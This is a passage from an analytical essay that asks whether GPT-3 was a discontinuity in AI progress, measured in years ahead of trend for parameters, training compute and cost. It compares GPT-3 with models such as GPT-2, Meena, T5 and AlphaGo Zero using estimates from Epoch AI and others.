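The spending on the *Great Eastern* produced the jump. The Manhattan Project was also a jump in spending, but physicists mostly came to believe that nuclear weapons were possible only from about 1939, and AI Impacts suggests that the money may have followed because a huge natural jump was by then in sight.

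### Metric, comparison, start date and curve

As with the cost of explosives, the answer for the first transatlantic telegraph cable depends on the metric. By AI Impacts' count, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in how fast it could deliver a short message. But Grace points out that it transmitted so slowly that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Some kinds of metric also jump more often than others. AI Impacts distinguishes features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to what the product is for, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six trends in product performance had 0.3. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in what they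 care about most and find many small ones. The evidence is thin, because the trends weren't chosen at random and only six of them measure performance. But it is a reason to be careful with parameter counts, which are a product feature in this sense, while loss is closer to performance.

Changing the unit need not change the number of years. If ships keep their proportions, weight grows as the cube of length, so on an exponential trend, switching from weight to length divides both logarithms in the formula by three and the number of years stays the same. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* nevertheless puts the *Great Eastern* only about 40 years ahead in length, apparently because it counts the years until another ship exceeded that length, which took 41.

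The size of a jump depends on which earlier cases are used to set the trend. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, because that record had barely moved since the pyramids. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest freestanding structures in existence at each date. In AI, the trend can be drawn from all large training runs or only from those for language models. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time comes from a series that begins with AlexNet, which recognised images, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, which played Go. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth covers only language models.

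The choice of start date can determine whether there is a jump. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in land speed records when it treated them as one linear trend. When it divided them into several shorter trends, it found four, the largest of 25 years. Jet-powered cars had raised the rate of progress from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, so the result depended heavily on where each trend began. Shah's calculation is just as sensitive to the start date. Extending only the slow years from 2018 to 2021, with less than one doubling in three years, would have put the state project at least 40 years ahead of trend instead of four.

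Analysts must also decide whether to fit the curve with data from after the event. When the first aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping, steamship speeds seemed to be growing exponentially. Later crossings showed that the growth was linear, and Korzekwa estimates that on that trend ships would have needed about 500 years to match the flight. That figure measures how far the flight departed from the real trend in ships. A forecaster at the time would have expected ships to match the flight much sooner, and that shorter time measures how wrong a reasonable forecast would have been.

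## GPT-3's parameters and compute against earlier trends

GPT-2 was the largest language model only briefly. Before GPT-3 came out, Nvidia trained Megatron-LM with 8.3 billion parameters, Google trained T5 with 11 billion, and Microsoft trained Turing-NLG with 17 billion. GPT-3 has 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 but only about ten times as many as Turing-NLG, which came out three months earlier.

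| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.6 × 10²² |
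| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The compute figures are Epoch AI's current estimates. Meena, a chatbot, has fewer parameters than any other model in the table except GPT-2, but only GPT-3 took more compute. How unusual GPT-3 looks therefore depends on whether we compare parameters or compute.

### Growth in parameters

Brown and colleagues compare GPT-3 only with earlier "non-sparse" models. A non-sparse, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse model contains many parallel groups of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* includes an extreme example, GShard, which Google trained in April 2020. GShard had 619 billion parameters but used only 0.25 percent of them for each token, and training it took about a twenty-fourth of GPT-3's compute. It makes sense to leave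 such models out, because their parameter counts are a very poor guide to what their developers invested.

GPT-3's tenfold increase in parameters over Turing-NLG in three and a half months was fast even for that period. Between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, the largest dense language model had grown 11-fold in almost exactly a year. At that pace, the largest model in late May 2020 would have had about 34 billion parameters. GPT-3 had five times as many, which puts it eight months ahead of the trend.

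One year of earlier growth is a short baseline. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2021 survey of parameter counts by Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón, which found that model sizes had doubled every 18 to 24 months since 2000 in all the fields it covered. But between 2016 and 2018, the doubling time for language models fell to four to eight months.

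*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found a similar break in a larger set of 238 notable models from all fields. Until 2018, model size grew by about 26 percent a year. From mid-2018 it grew about eightfold a year, if a single trend describes the later models.

Measured from Turing-NLG, GPT-3 came ten months earlier than it would have if model sizes had grown eightfold a year, and almost two years earlier than if they had doubled every eight months, the slow end of the 2021 survey's range. The comparison is partly circular because both surveys fitted their later trends to data that include GPT-3 and its successors. But both found that the faster growth in model size began in 2018 or earlier, before GPT-3.

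Tenfold jumps in the size of the largest language model are rare. Villalobos and colleagues found about four among the 71 language models in their collection, and only two, Word2Vec and GPT-3, came after 2010. Word2Vec, a 2013 Google system that turns words into lists of numbers, is so unlike later language models that the researchers treat it as an outlier when they describe the trend.

### Few models between 20 and 70 billion parameters

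After GPT-3, developers published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but hardly any in between. Villalobos and colleagues call this the parameter gap. To see whether it could be chance, they simulated 10,000 collections of models scattered at random around a steady exponential trend and looked for the widest gap with at least ten models on each side. A gap as wide as the real one almost never appeared when they included models from all fields, and appeared about 2 percent of the time when they included only language models.

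Some models did fall in the gap. Anthropic trained a model with 52 billion parameters, and several developers trained models of intermediate size as smaller versions of a larger one. The researchers counted only the largest model from each paper, so they left out these smaller versions.

One explanation is the difficulty of training a model too large for one server. Training needs memory for the parameters and for the values the training program tracks for each one, so a single graphics processor of the time could handle only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and a server with 8 or 16 processors could handle about 20 billion. Larger models had to be split across servers, which exchange data more slowly than the processors inside one server do. Splitting them took a lot of new code and expertise. Once a developer had done this work, larger models used the hardware more efficiently, so there was little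 reason to stop at 30 billion parameters.

Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters are just below this limit, which is consistent with the explanation. If the explanation is right, GPT-3's jump in size came partly from a fixed amount of engineering work that made intermediate sizes not worth building. But developers who corresponded with Villalobos and colleagues did not name the limit as a major factor in their choice of size.

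The researchers found more support for another explanation, that GPT-3 itself created the gap. Anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text had to build a comparably large model or find a better method. Most models above the gap did set records for generating text, usually in English or Chinese. Those below it were mostly for other purposes, such as understanding text, or for trying out new methods. A weakness of this explanation is that no gap appeared after Word2Vec, which was also ten times larger than its predecessors.

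GPT-3's jump in parameters was real and large enough to influence the models other developers built. It is much less clear that there was a similar gap in training compute. Villalobos and colleagues see only a small one, and only among language models.

### Why parameters overstate the investment

A developer can spend the same compute on a large model and little text or on a small model and a lot of text. OpenAI chose a large model and little text. Brown and colleagues explain that they relied on OpenAI's earlier work on scaling laws, and that they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. (Later research found that GPT-3 had too few tokens for its size.)

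Training compute does not always rise with parameter count. RoBERTa-Large, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, has 355 million parameters. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 has 2.7 billion, almost eight times as many, yet OpenAI estimates that the two took about the same compute to train, roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Models with more parameters did not always take more compute to train. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, about 30 percent less than for T5-11B, which has 2 billion fewer parameters. Turing-NLG was the largest dense language model when it came out, but it took about half as much compute as T5-11B.

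Meena is the most important case because Google published it four months before GPT-3. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, written mostly by Google employees with access to the company's own measurements, reports that Google trained Meena on 1,024 TPUv3 chips for 30 days. Each chip averaged 42.3 trillion operations per second, for a total of 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, or 36 percent of GPT-3's compute.

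A rougher estimate from 2021 puts Meena at 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 57 percent of GPT-3. It assumes that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed for the same 30 days. Reaching that total would require a peak of 210 trillion operations per second per chip, but Google rates the chip at 123 trillion, so the lower estimate of Meena's compute is more credible.

Meena's compute would be enough to train its 2.6 billion parameters on about 7 trillion tokens, some 24 times as many as GPT-3 processed. If OpenAI had spent GPT-3's compute on 7 trillion tokens, its model would have had only about 7 billion parameters. That is smaller than Megatron-LM, so it would not have been a jump in size.

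GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much total compute as the largest earlier language model, so part of its tenfold lead in parameters came from how OpenAI divided its compute.

### GPT-3's compute in years ahead of trend

The years-ahead formula converts increases in parameters or compute into time. For example, GPT-3 took 165 times as much compute as GPT-2. If compute normally grows 9.5-fold a year, a 165-fold increase takes 2.27 years. OpenAI announced GPT-3 1.28 years after GPT-2, so GPT-3 was one year ahead of the trend.

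The rate of 9.5 comes from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI and has a 90 percent confidence interval of 7.4 to 12.2. The analysis covers notable language models from June 2017, when Google introduced the transformer, to May 2024. Most of the data are from after GPT-3, so a forecaster could not have known this rate in 2020.

Epoch AI's rate of 6.9-fold a year for the frontier before June 2020 is better in that respect. It covers models from 2010 onward, in every field, that were among the ten largest by compute when they were released. The third rate, which OpenAI published two years before GPT-3, is a doubling every 3.4 months, or 11.5-fold a year.

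The table gives GPT-3's position in years, with a minus sign where it was behind the trend:

| Starting point | Compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's compute as a multiple | At 9.5-fold a year | At 6.9-fold a year | Doubling every 3.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 165 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B, October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 9.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
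| Meena, January 2020 (lower estimate) | 1.12 × 10²³ | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Meena, January 2020 (higher estimate) | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 (older estimate) | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.5 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 (newest estimate) | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 480 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

(AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero are systems from the British company DeepMind that play the video game StarCraft II and the board game Go.)

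How far GPT-3 was ahead of trend depends more on the trend's starting point than on its growth rate. GPT-3 was about a year ahead of a trend that starts at GPT-2, and close to one that starts at Meena or AlphaStar. None of these figures is near AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, which is unsurprising for a quantity that grows this fast.

The compute estimates are also uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues expect most of theirs to be accurate to within a factor of about two. An error of that size in the starting model's compute moves GPT-3's position by about four months, so its lead of one or two months over the trend from Meena can't be distinguished from no lead. The uncertainty is larger for GPT-2. If GPT-3 took between 65 and 440 times as much compute as GPT-2, it was between 0.6 and 1.9 years ahead of the trend from GPT-2, using Epoch AI's two rates.

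Growth of 6.9-fold a year may also be too fast for the years just before GPT-3. Epoch AI found that frontier growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. At that rate, GPT-3 was 2.3 years ahead of the trend projected from GPT-2, one year ahead of the trend from T5-11B, and less than five months ahead of the trend from Meena. However, Epoch AI fitted the slower rate to data up to 2024 and warns that it is sensitive to where the break falls and which models are left out.

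GPT-2 is the right baseline for measuring how fast OpenAI increased its own training runs, but a poor one for judging whether GPT-3 was out of line with AI in general, because GPT-2 wasn't at the frontier of training compute. By Epoch AI's current figures, the neural translation system that Google described in September 2016 took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, over three times as much as GPT-2, and ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition model from May 2018, took 8.7 × 10²¹.

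### The increases of 2019 and early 2020

According to Epoch AI's current figures, the compute record rose by only about a third in the three years after Google's translation system. Then, in six weeks of September and October 2019, it rose thirteenfold, from 8.7 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Large language models from Nvidia and Google contributed to the increase, and DeepMind's AlphaStar set the new record. GPT-3 came seven months later and raised the record by a factor of less than three.

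Among language models alone, the increase was spread over more steps:

| Model | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (Facebook) | July 2019 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 |
| Megatron-BERT (Nvidia) | September 2019 | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.6 |
| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.5 |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 |

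(Epoch AI's figure for RoBERTa-Large is about twice OpenAI's. With OpenAI's figure, the record before Megatron-BERT would be 6.6 × 10²¹, and Nvidia's step would be somewhat larger.)

From RoBERTa-Large to GPT-3, the compute record for language models rose 37-fold in eleven months, far more than any of the three growth rates predicts. Compute therefore does seem to have jumped, but Nvidia, Google and OpenAI each contributed to the increase, and OpenAI added only the last factor of 2.8. Google's step from T5-11B to Meena was slightly larger, although the estimates are too rough to rank the two steps reliably.

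One forecaster in the 2020 dispute over GPT-3 had acknowledged that investment might have jumped in 2018 or 2019, and the guess about 2019 looks right. Someone who compared only OpenAI's models would have missed the intermediate steps and seen a single enormous increase.

These records include only published information. A company may have trained a larger model without disclosing it, which would make GPT-3 less unusual. The figures also cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

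### AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's trend

The table of years has two compute estimates for AlphaGo Zero, which differ by a factor of more than 300. GPT-3 was over two years behind the trend on the older estimate, but close to the trend or slightly ahead on the newest.

In *AI and Compute*, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the usual statement of Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued, the largest run in May 2020 would have used about 590 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

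Lyzhov, who wrote the 2021 essay on the end of OpenAI's trend, added seven later models to OpenAI's data. Sevilla and colleagues report that GPT-3 was the largest 2020 model in that collection and took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which set the record in 2017. That implies a doubling time of about four and a half years. On this evidence, frontier growth stalled almost as soon as OpenAI published its trend.

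*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) still listed AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as the first models above 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's current table puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The difference almost certainly comes from whether the estimate includes self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, and its neural network had to run many times to choose each move. DeepMind reported 29 million such games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. At about 200 moves a game, this comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as GPT-3's training used.

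Adjusting the network's parameters took far less compute. DeepMind used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions, and learning from each position takes about 100 billion operations. Multiplying these gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which matches Epoch AI's new figure.

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time depends heavily on the same choice. With the new figure, compute increased about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, instead of 300,000-fold. Calculated from those two endpoints alone, the doubling time is 5.8 months. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months using 93 models from 2012 to 2022.

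### Whether the AlphaGo systems belong in the trend

In its 2024 analysis, which still used the high estimates, Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master out of its preferred fit for the frontier. It excluded them because they are not typical of modern machine learning, since most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and because these two systems alone distort the trend, making growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards.

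Sevilla and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the models that set records for compute between 2016 and 2022, both with and without the two AlphaGo systems. Without them, the trend explained 93 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and the doubling time was 7.5 months. With them, it explained 66 percent, and the doubling time could have been anywhere from 2.3 to 19.3 months. The two systems therefore fit badly with the others, but that is a weak reason to exclude them, because removing outliers improves almost any fit.

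The argument for counting the computation used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games is that DeepMind had to produce them with its own chips, whereas people had already written GPT-3's training text. If the question is how much computation a company was willing to devote to one AI system, the games should count, which removes most of the case for calling GPT-3 unprecedented.

But AlphaGo Zero is a bad place to start a trend line, even if the games count. Rahman and colleagues note that the two AlphaGo systems took over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. A line that starts from such an outlier and rises at the normal rate will pass far above most later models, so the figure of 2.4 years behind trend mainly reflects how far ahead AlphaGo Zero was in 2017. It does show that GPT-3's total compute was not far beyond what a large company had already used.

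Sevilla and colleagues favour a third treatment, which groups AlphaGo with GPT-3. They think a separate trend of large-scale models began in late 2015, when big companies started training a few flagship systems with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. It starts at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and doubles every 9.9 months, which gives roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP for May 2020. GPT-3 used one and a half times that, putting it about six months ahead of the trend.

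The weakness is in how the large-scale models were chosen. The researchers first picked them by eye, then set a numerical threshold that reproduced the choice, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction. Moving the threshold changes the doubling time only a little, from 10.3 to 11.6 months in one comparison. But any high-compute model will look ordinary in a group made up of the models that used the most compute. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times above the trend for all the other models.

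### When language models reached the frontier

Epoch AI says language models grew fast because they started far below the frontier of AI and caught up with it around 2020. A field that starts behind can grow faster than the frontier, but only until it catches up.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit this account. By Epoch AI's current figures, the largest known training run when OpenAI announced GPT-2 had used 4.6 times as much compute as GPT-2. The 165-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was therefore a factor of 4.6 to reach that frontier and a factor of 36 beyond it. If the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games counts as training compute, most of the increase was catching up, with a factor of 110 to reach the frontier and 1.5 beyond it.

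To test for a slowdown, Epoch AI fitted four curves to the compute of language models that were among the ten largest when they came out: a steady exponential, an exponential whose growth rate changes at some date, an exponential that can also jump up or down at that date, and a hyperbola. An exponential with a break always fits at least as well as a steady one, so Epoch AI compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises each extra adjustable number and where lower is better.

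| Curve | Score | Growth after the break | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 151.2 | 10.0-fold a year throughout | None |
| Change in growth rate | 136.3 | 5.0-fold a year | June 2020 |
| Change in growth rate and a jump | 135.7 | 6.7-fold a year | June 2020 |
| Hyperbola | 169.9 | Keeps rising | None |

Allowing the growth rate to change improves the score by 15 points, which is strong evidence against a steady exponential. Epoch AI also redrew its sample 1,000 times at random, and the curve with a changed growth rate scored better than the steady one in 98 percent of the draws. The estimated break falls within days of GPT-3's release, but the 90 percent interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021, so the data aren't precise enough to link the slowdown to GPT-3 itself.

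Allowing a jump in addition to a slowdown around 2020 improves the score by only 0.6, which is negligible, and the curve with the jump was slightly worse at predicting models left out of the fit. So there is good evidence that growth in compute slowed around 2020, but almost none that compute also jumped at that time.

This is weaker evidence against a jump by GPT-3 than it may seem. The test fits a curve to many models, so one unusually large model has little influence on the result. The test could detect a step that the leading developers took together, but it could miss a single model that one company trained well above the trend.

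Whether a slowdown appears also depends on which models are included. When Epoch AI tested all notable language models since the transformer, a steady exponential trend had the best score, and a trend with a changed growth rate scored best in only 23 percent of the random draws. That group contains many small models, whose compute varies enormously, so a change among the largest models is harder to detect.

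## What GPT-3 cost and how unusual the sum was

The compute in a training run depends on how much a developer spends and how much arithmetic each dollar buys:

compute = dollars × operations per dollar

Compute can jump without anyone spending more, because operations per dollar rise when chips get faster or cheaper, or when engineers keep the same chips busier. OpenAI did not publish what GPT-3 cost, and outside estimates run from $0.7 million to $49 million. Much of that range comes from people measuring different things.

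### Rent, wear and the whole project

The simplest measure of cost is the rental price of the final training run, which is the number of chip-hours times a cloud company's hourly price per chip. It usually overstates what a large developer pays, because big customers negotiate discounts and the rental price includes the cloud company's profit.

Hardware wear is the value that the chips lose during the run, mostly because better chips come out. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assume that this value falls by about 28 percent a year. Their method works out as follows for the 10,000 V100 chips and 14.8 days that GPT-3 reportedly took:

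1. A V100 cost about $11,500 in 2018. Its share of the server and the network brings this to about $23,800.
2. By spring 2020, that equipment was worth about $13,700 per chip.
3. In 14.8 days it lost 1.3 percent of its value, or about $180.
4. Ten thousand chips together lost about $1.8 million.

Electricity adds about $170,000, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023).

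The project's full cost also includes smaller trial models, failed runs, testing and salaries. Cottier and colleagues assume that a project uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-3 the multiple must be at least 1.14, because the smaller versions OpenAI published took 14 percent as much compute as the large one.

### Estimates for GPT-3

The best-known estimate of GPT-3's training cost is $4.6 million, from Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda. Li assumed that a V100 chip performs 28 trillion operations per second, calculated that one chip would need 355 years to train the model, and multiplied that time by Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour. The assumed speed was close to the actual average, which seems to have been about 25 trillion. At 25 trillion, the run took 3.55 million chip-hours, which would cost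 $5.3 million at Lambda's price. Stanford University's AI Index, whose figures Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time* reprints, gives a rental price of $4.3 million, so Li's figure is a reasonable middle value.

Epoch AI's 2023 report arrives at only $1.1 million because it measures wear. It spreads the price of a V100 over two years of use, which comes to $0.52 an hour, about a third of Lambda's price. It also assumes that the chips ran at 35 percent of their peak speed, when the real figure was probably about 20 percent. With the longer chip-hours, the same hourly cost gives about $1.8 million, in agreement with the calculation above. (The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as both methods start from retail prices for the V100.)

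A 2022 estimate puts the final run much higher, at $12 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $33 million. That implies about $3.40 per chip-hour, more than twice Lambda's price, which seems high for a customer with a special relationship to its cloud provider. The same estimate puts all the compute for the project at $49 million, about four times the cost of the final run.

| What the estimate covers | Basis | GPT-3's cost |
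|---|---|---|
| Wear, final run | Epoch AI, average price trend for all graphics processors | $0.7 million |
| Wear, final run | Epoch AI, price of the V100 | $1.1 million |
| Wear, final run | Method of Cottier and colleagues, reported chip-hours | $1.8 million |
| Rent, final run | AI Index | $4.3 million |
| Rent, final run | Li | $4.6 million |
| Compute, final run | 2022 estimate | $12 million ($5–33 million) |
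| Wear, whole project | Cottier and colleagues | $4 million |
| Compute, whole project | 2022 estimate | $49 million ($15–130 million) |

None of these figures includes salaries. In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues studied, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost, and research staff made up most of the rest. If GPT-3 was similar, its $4 million of hardware wear implies a total of $6 million to $9 million, though the researchers warn that pay is especially hard to estimate for OpenAI's early years. One forum user recalls OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, putting the total at about $20 million, but isn't sure where he said it.

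The final training run probably cost about $2 million in hardware wear, or $4.6 million if the hardware was rented. The cost of the whole project is far less certain, and anything from $6 million to a few tens of millions is plausible.

### How much of the increase since GPT-2 was money

Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 (32 of Google's TPUv3 processors × 168 hours × $8 an hour). This is a rental price, so the comparable figure for GPT-3 is Li's $4.6 million, which is 107 times as much.

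Training GPT-3 took about 165 times as much compute as training GPT-2 and cost about 110 times as much, so each dollar bought about 1.5 times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 92 percent of the increase in compute.

The main weakness of this split is the uncertainty about GPT-2's hardware. If the 32 processors were single chips rather than the four-chip devices that rented for $8 an hour, GPT-2 cost only about $11,000. But it would also have used a quarter of the compute, so operations per dollar stay the same. A TPUv3 device running at 30 to 50 percent of its peak speed delivered between 6.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar of rent. GPT-3's figure was about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ at Li's price.

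| Assumption about GPT-2 | GPT-3's compute as a multiple | Its cost as a multiple | Operations per dollar as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for $43,000 | 165 | 107 | 1.5 |
| 32 four-chip devices at 30–50 percent of peak | 65–110 | 107 | 0.6–1.0 |
| 32 single chips at 30–50 percent of peak | 260–440 | 428 | 0.6–1.0 |

Under any of these assumptions, cheaper computation explains little or none of the growth. This is plausible because the TPUv3 and the version of the V100 that Cottier and colleagues price both came out in 2018, so OpenAI had no new generation of chips to use. Even the general trend would have helped only slightly. In the trend Epoch AI used, graphics processors' performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which gives a factor of 1.4 over the fifteen months between the two models.

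OpenAI mostly just used more chips. GPT-2 had at most 128 of them for a week, and GPT-3 reportedly had 10,000 for two weeks.

Spending normally accounts for a little less of the growth in compute than it did for GPT-3. In Epoch AI's figures, compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, so computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for 78 percent of the growth in compute.

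### Microsoft's investment and the cluster

OpenAI's access to so many chips came through Microsoft. In July 2019, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Microsoft (2019) announced a multiyear partnership and an investment of $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) explained that building increasingly powerful AI "requires a lot of capital for computational power", and made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of the cash might therefore return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. A list price is a poor guide to what OpenAI paid, partly because the two companies could agree on their own price for computing and Microsoft paid for the hardware.

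In May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3, Microsoft described a supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI. The machine had more than 285,000 CPU cores and 10,000 GPUs, and Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. Altman said that OpenAI had worked out what its dream system would look like and Microsoft had been able to build it. Microsoft didn't mention GPT-3 in its description, but Li reports that OpenAI trained the model on V100 GPUs in part of a cluster Microsoft provided, and this was presumably the same machine.

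At a retail price of $23,800 per chip, including servers and networking, 10,000 V100s would have cost about $240 million, although Microsoft surely paid less. GPT-3's final run occupied such a cluster for two weeks, and in two years of constant use the cluster could have completed about fifty runs of that size.

The training run cost far less than the commitment that made it possible. Someone first had to pay for the cluster, which cost more than a hundred times as much as the hardware wear from training GPT-3. The $4.6 million run was a small use of that cluster, equal to less than half a percent of Microsoft's investment.

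### What other developers had already spent

A hundredfold increase at one company may mean only that it had been spending very little before. The $43,000 spent on GPT-2 was a tiny sum for a technology company, and DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, had paid for far more expensive projects years earlier.

The most important comparison is AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. Its practice games count toward its cost whether or not they count as training compute. Using the average price trend for graphics processors, Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million and GPT-3 cost $0.7 million. By this method, no system cost more than AlphaGo Zero until 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters.

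AlphaGo Zero looks far more expensive at rental prices. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* calculates that a smaller version, which trained for three days, needed about 6,380 TPUs. Renting them at $6.50 per TPU-hour would have cost $3.0 million. The full version trained for about 40 days, and Epoch AI cites a similar calculation that puts its cost at $35 million, nearly eight times GPT-3's rental price.

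*Wired* also reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's hardware had cost as much as $35 million. Epoch AI takes this to be the purchase price of the TPUs and argues that the training must have cost at least half as much, because DeepMind probably used the chips for other projects of similar size. That seems too high. If hardware worth $35 million loses 28 percent of its value in a year, it loses about $1.2 million in 40 days, which is close to the estimate of $1.5 million and somewhat below the $1.8 million of wear for GPT-3.

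GPT-3 may have cost between an eighth and about one and a half times as much as AlphaGo Zero. It was not clearly the most expensive training run in AI, and if it was, it exceeded AlphaGo Zero's 2017 record by a small margin.

Two projects from the months before GPT-3 make its cost look even less unusual. AlphaStar consisted of 12 agents that each trained for 44 days. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* assumes that each agent used 32 four-chip TPUv3 devices, which would have cost $3.2 million in total at $8 per device per hour. At the same price, Meena's 30 days on 1,024 TPUv3 chips would have cost about $1.5 million. Google paid less than this for its own chips, but OpenAI probably paid less than list price too.

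The chip counts show a similar pattern. Epoch AI lists 10,000 chips for GPT-3, more than six times the 1,536 it lists for OpenAI Five, the company's earlier system for playing the video game Dota 2. But GPT-3's total was only about twice the 5,064 chips that DeepMind had used in 2017 for AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero.

The jump in spending was therefore mainly OpenAI's. GPT-3's rental price was about three times Meena's, a moderate increase for language models, and the increase for AI as a whole was small or absent. The jump still mattered to other developers, because a company without its own chip business or data centres could now train at the largest scale if a partner paid for the hardware.

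### Years ahead of the trend in spending

Cottier and colleagues measured how training costs normally grow, using 41 frontier models from late 2015 to 2023. The cost of hardware wear and electricity grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave a rate of 2.4-fold in September 2025, but Epoch AI had raised its figure to 3.5-fold by November 2026.

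The table compares GPT-3's rental price of $4.6 million with earlier models and shows how many years ahead of each trend it was.

| Starting point | Rental price | GPT-3's price as a multiple | At 2.5-fold a year | At 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | $35 million | 0.13 | −4.8 | −4.2 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | $43,000 | 107 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large, July 2019 | $160,000 | 29 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
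| AlphaStar, October 2019 | $3.2 million | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Meena, January 2020 | $1.5 million | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

GPT-3's cost was two to four years ahead of a trend that starts at GPT-2, and its compute was about one year ahead. The lead in cost is larger because spending normally grows more slowly than compute, while OpenAI increased the two almost equally. But GPT-3 was less than a year ahead of a trend that starts at Meena, and slightly behind one that starts at AlphaStar.

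These figures are rough. The rental prices come from different cloud companies, and if one of them is wrong by a factor of two, GPT-3's position moves by seven to nine months. Estimating AlphaGo Zero's cost from hardware wear instead of rental prices shrinks the largest gap considerably, but GPT-3 remains more than two years behind that trend. Both growth rates depend heavily on models that came after GPT-3.

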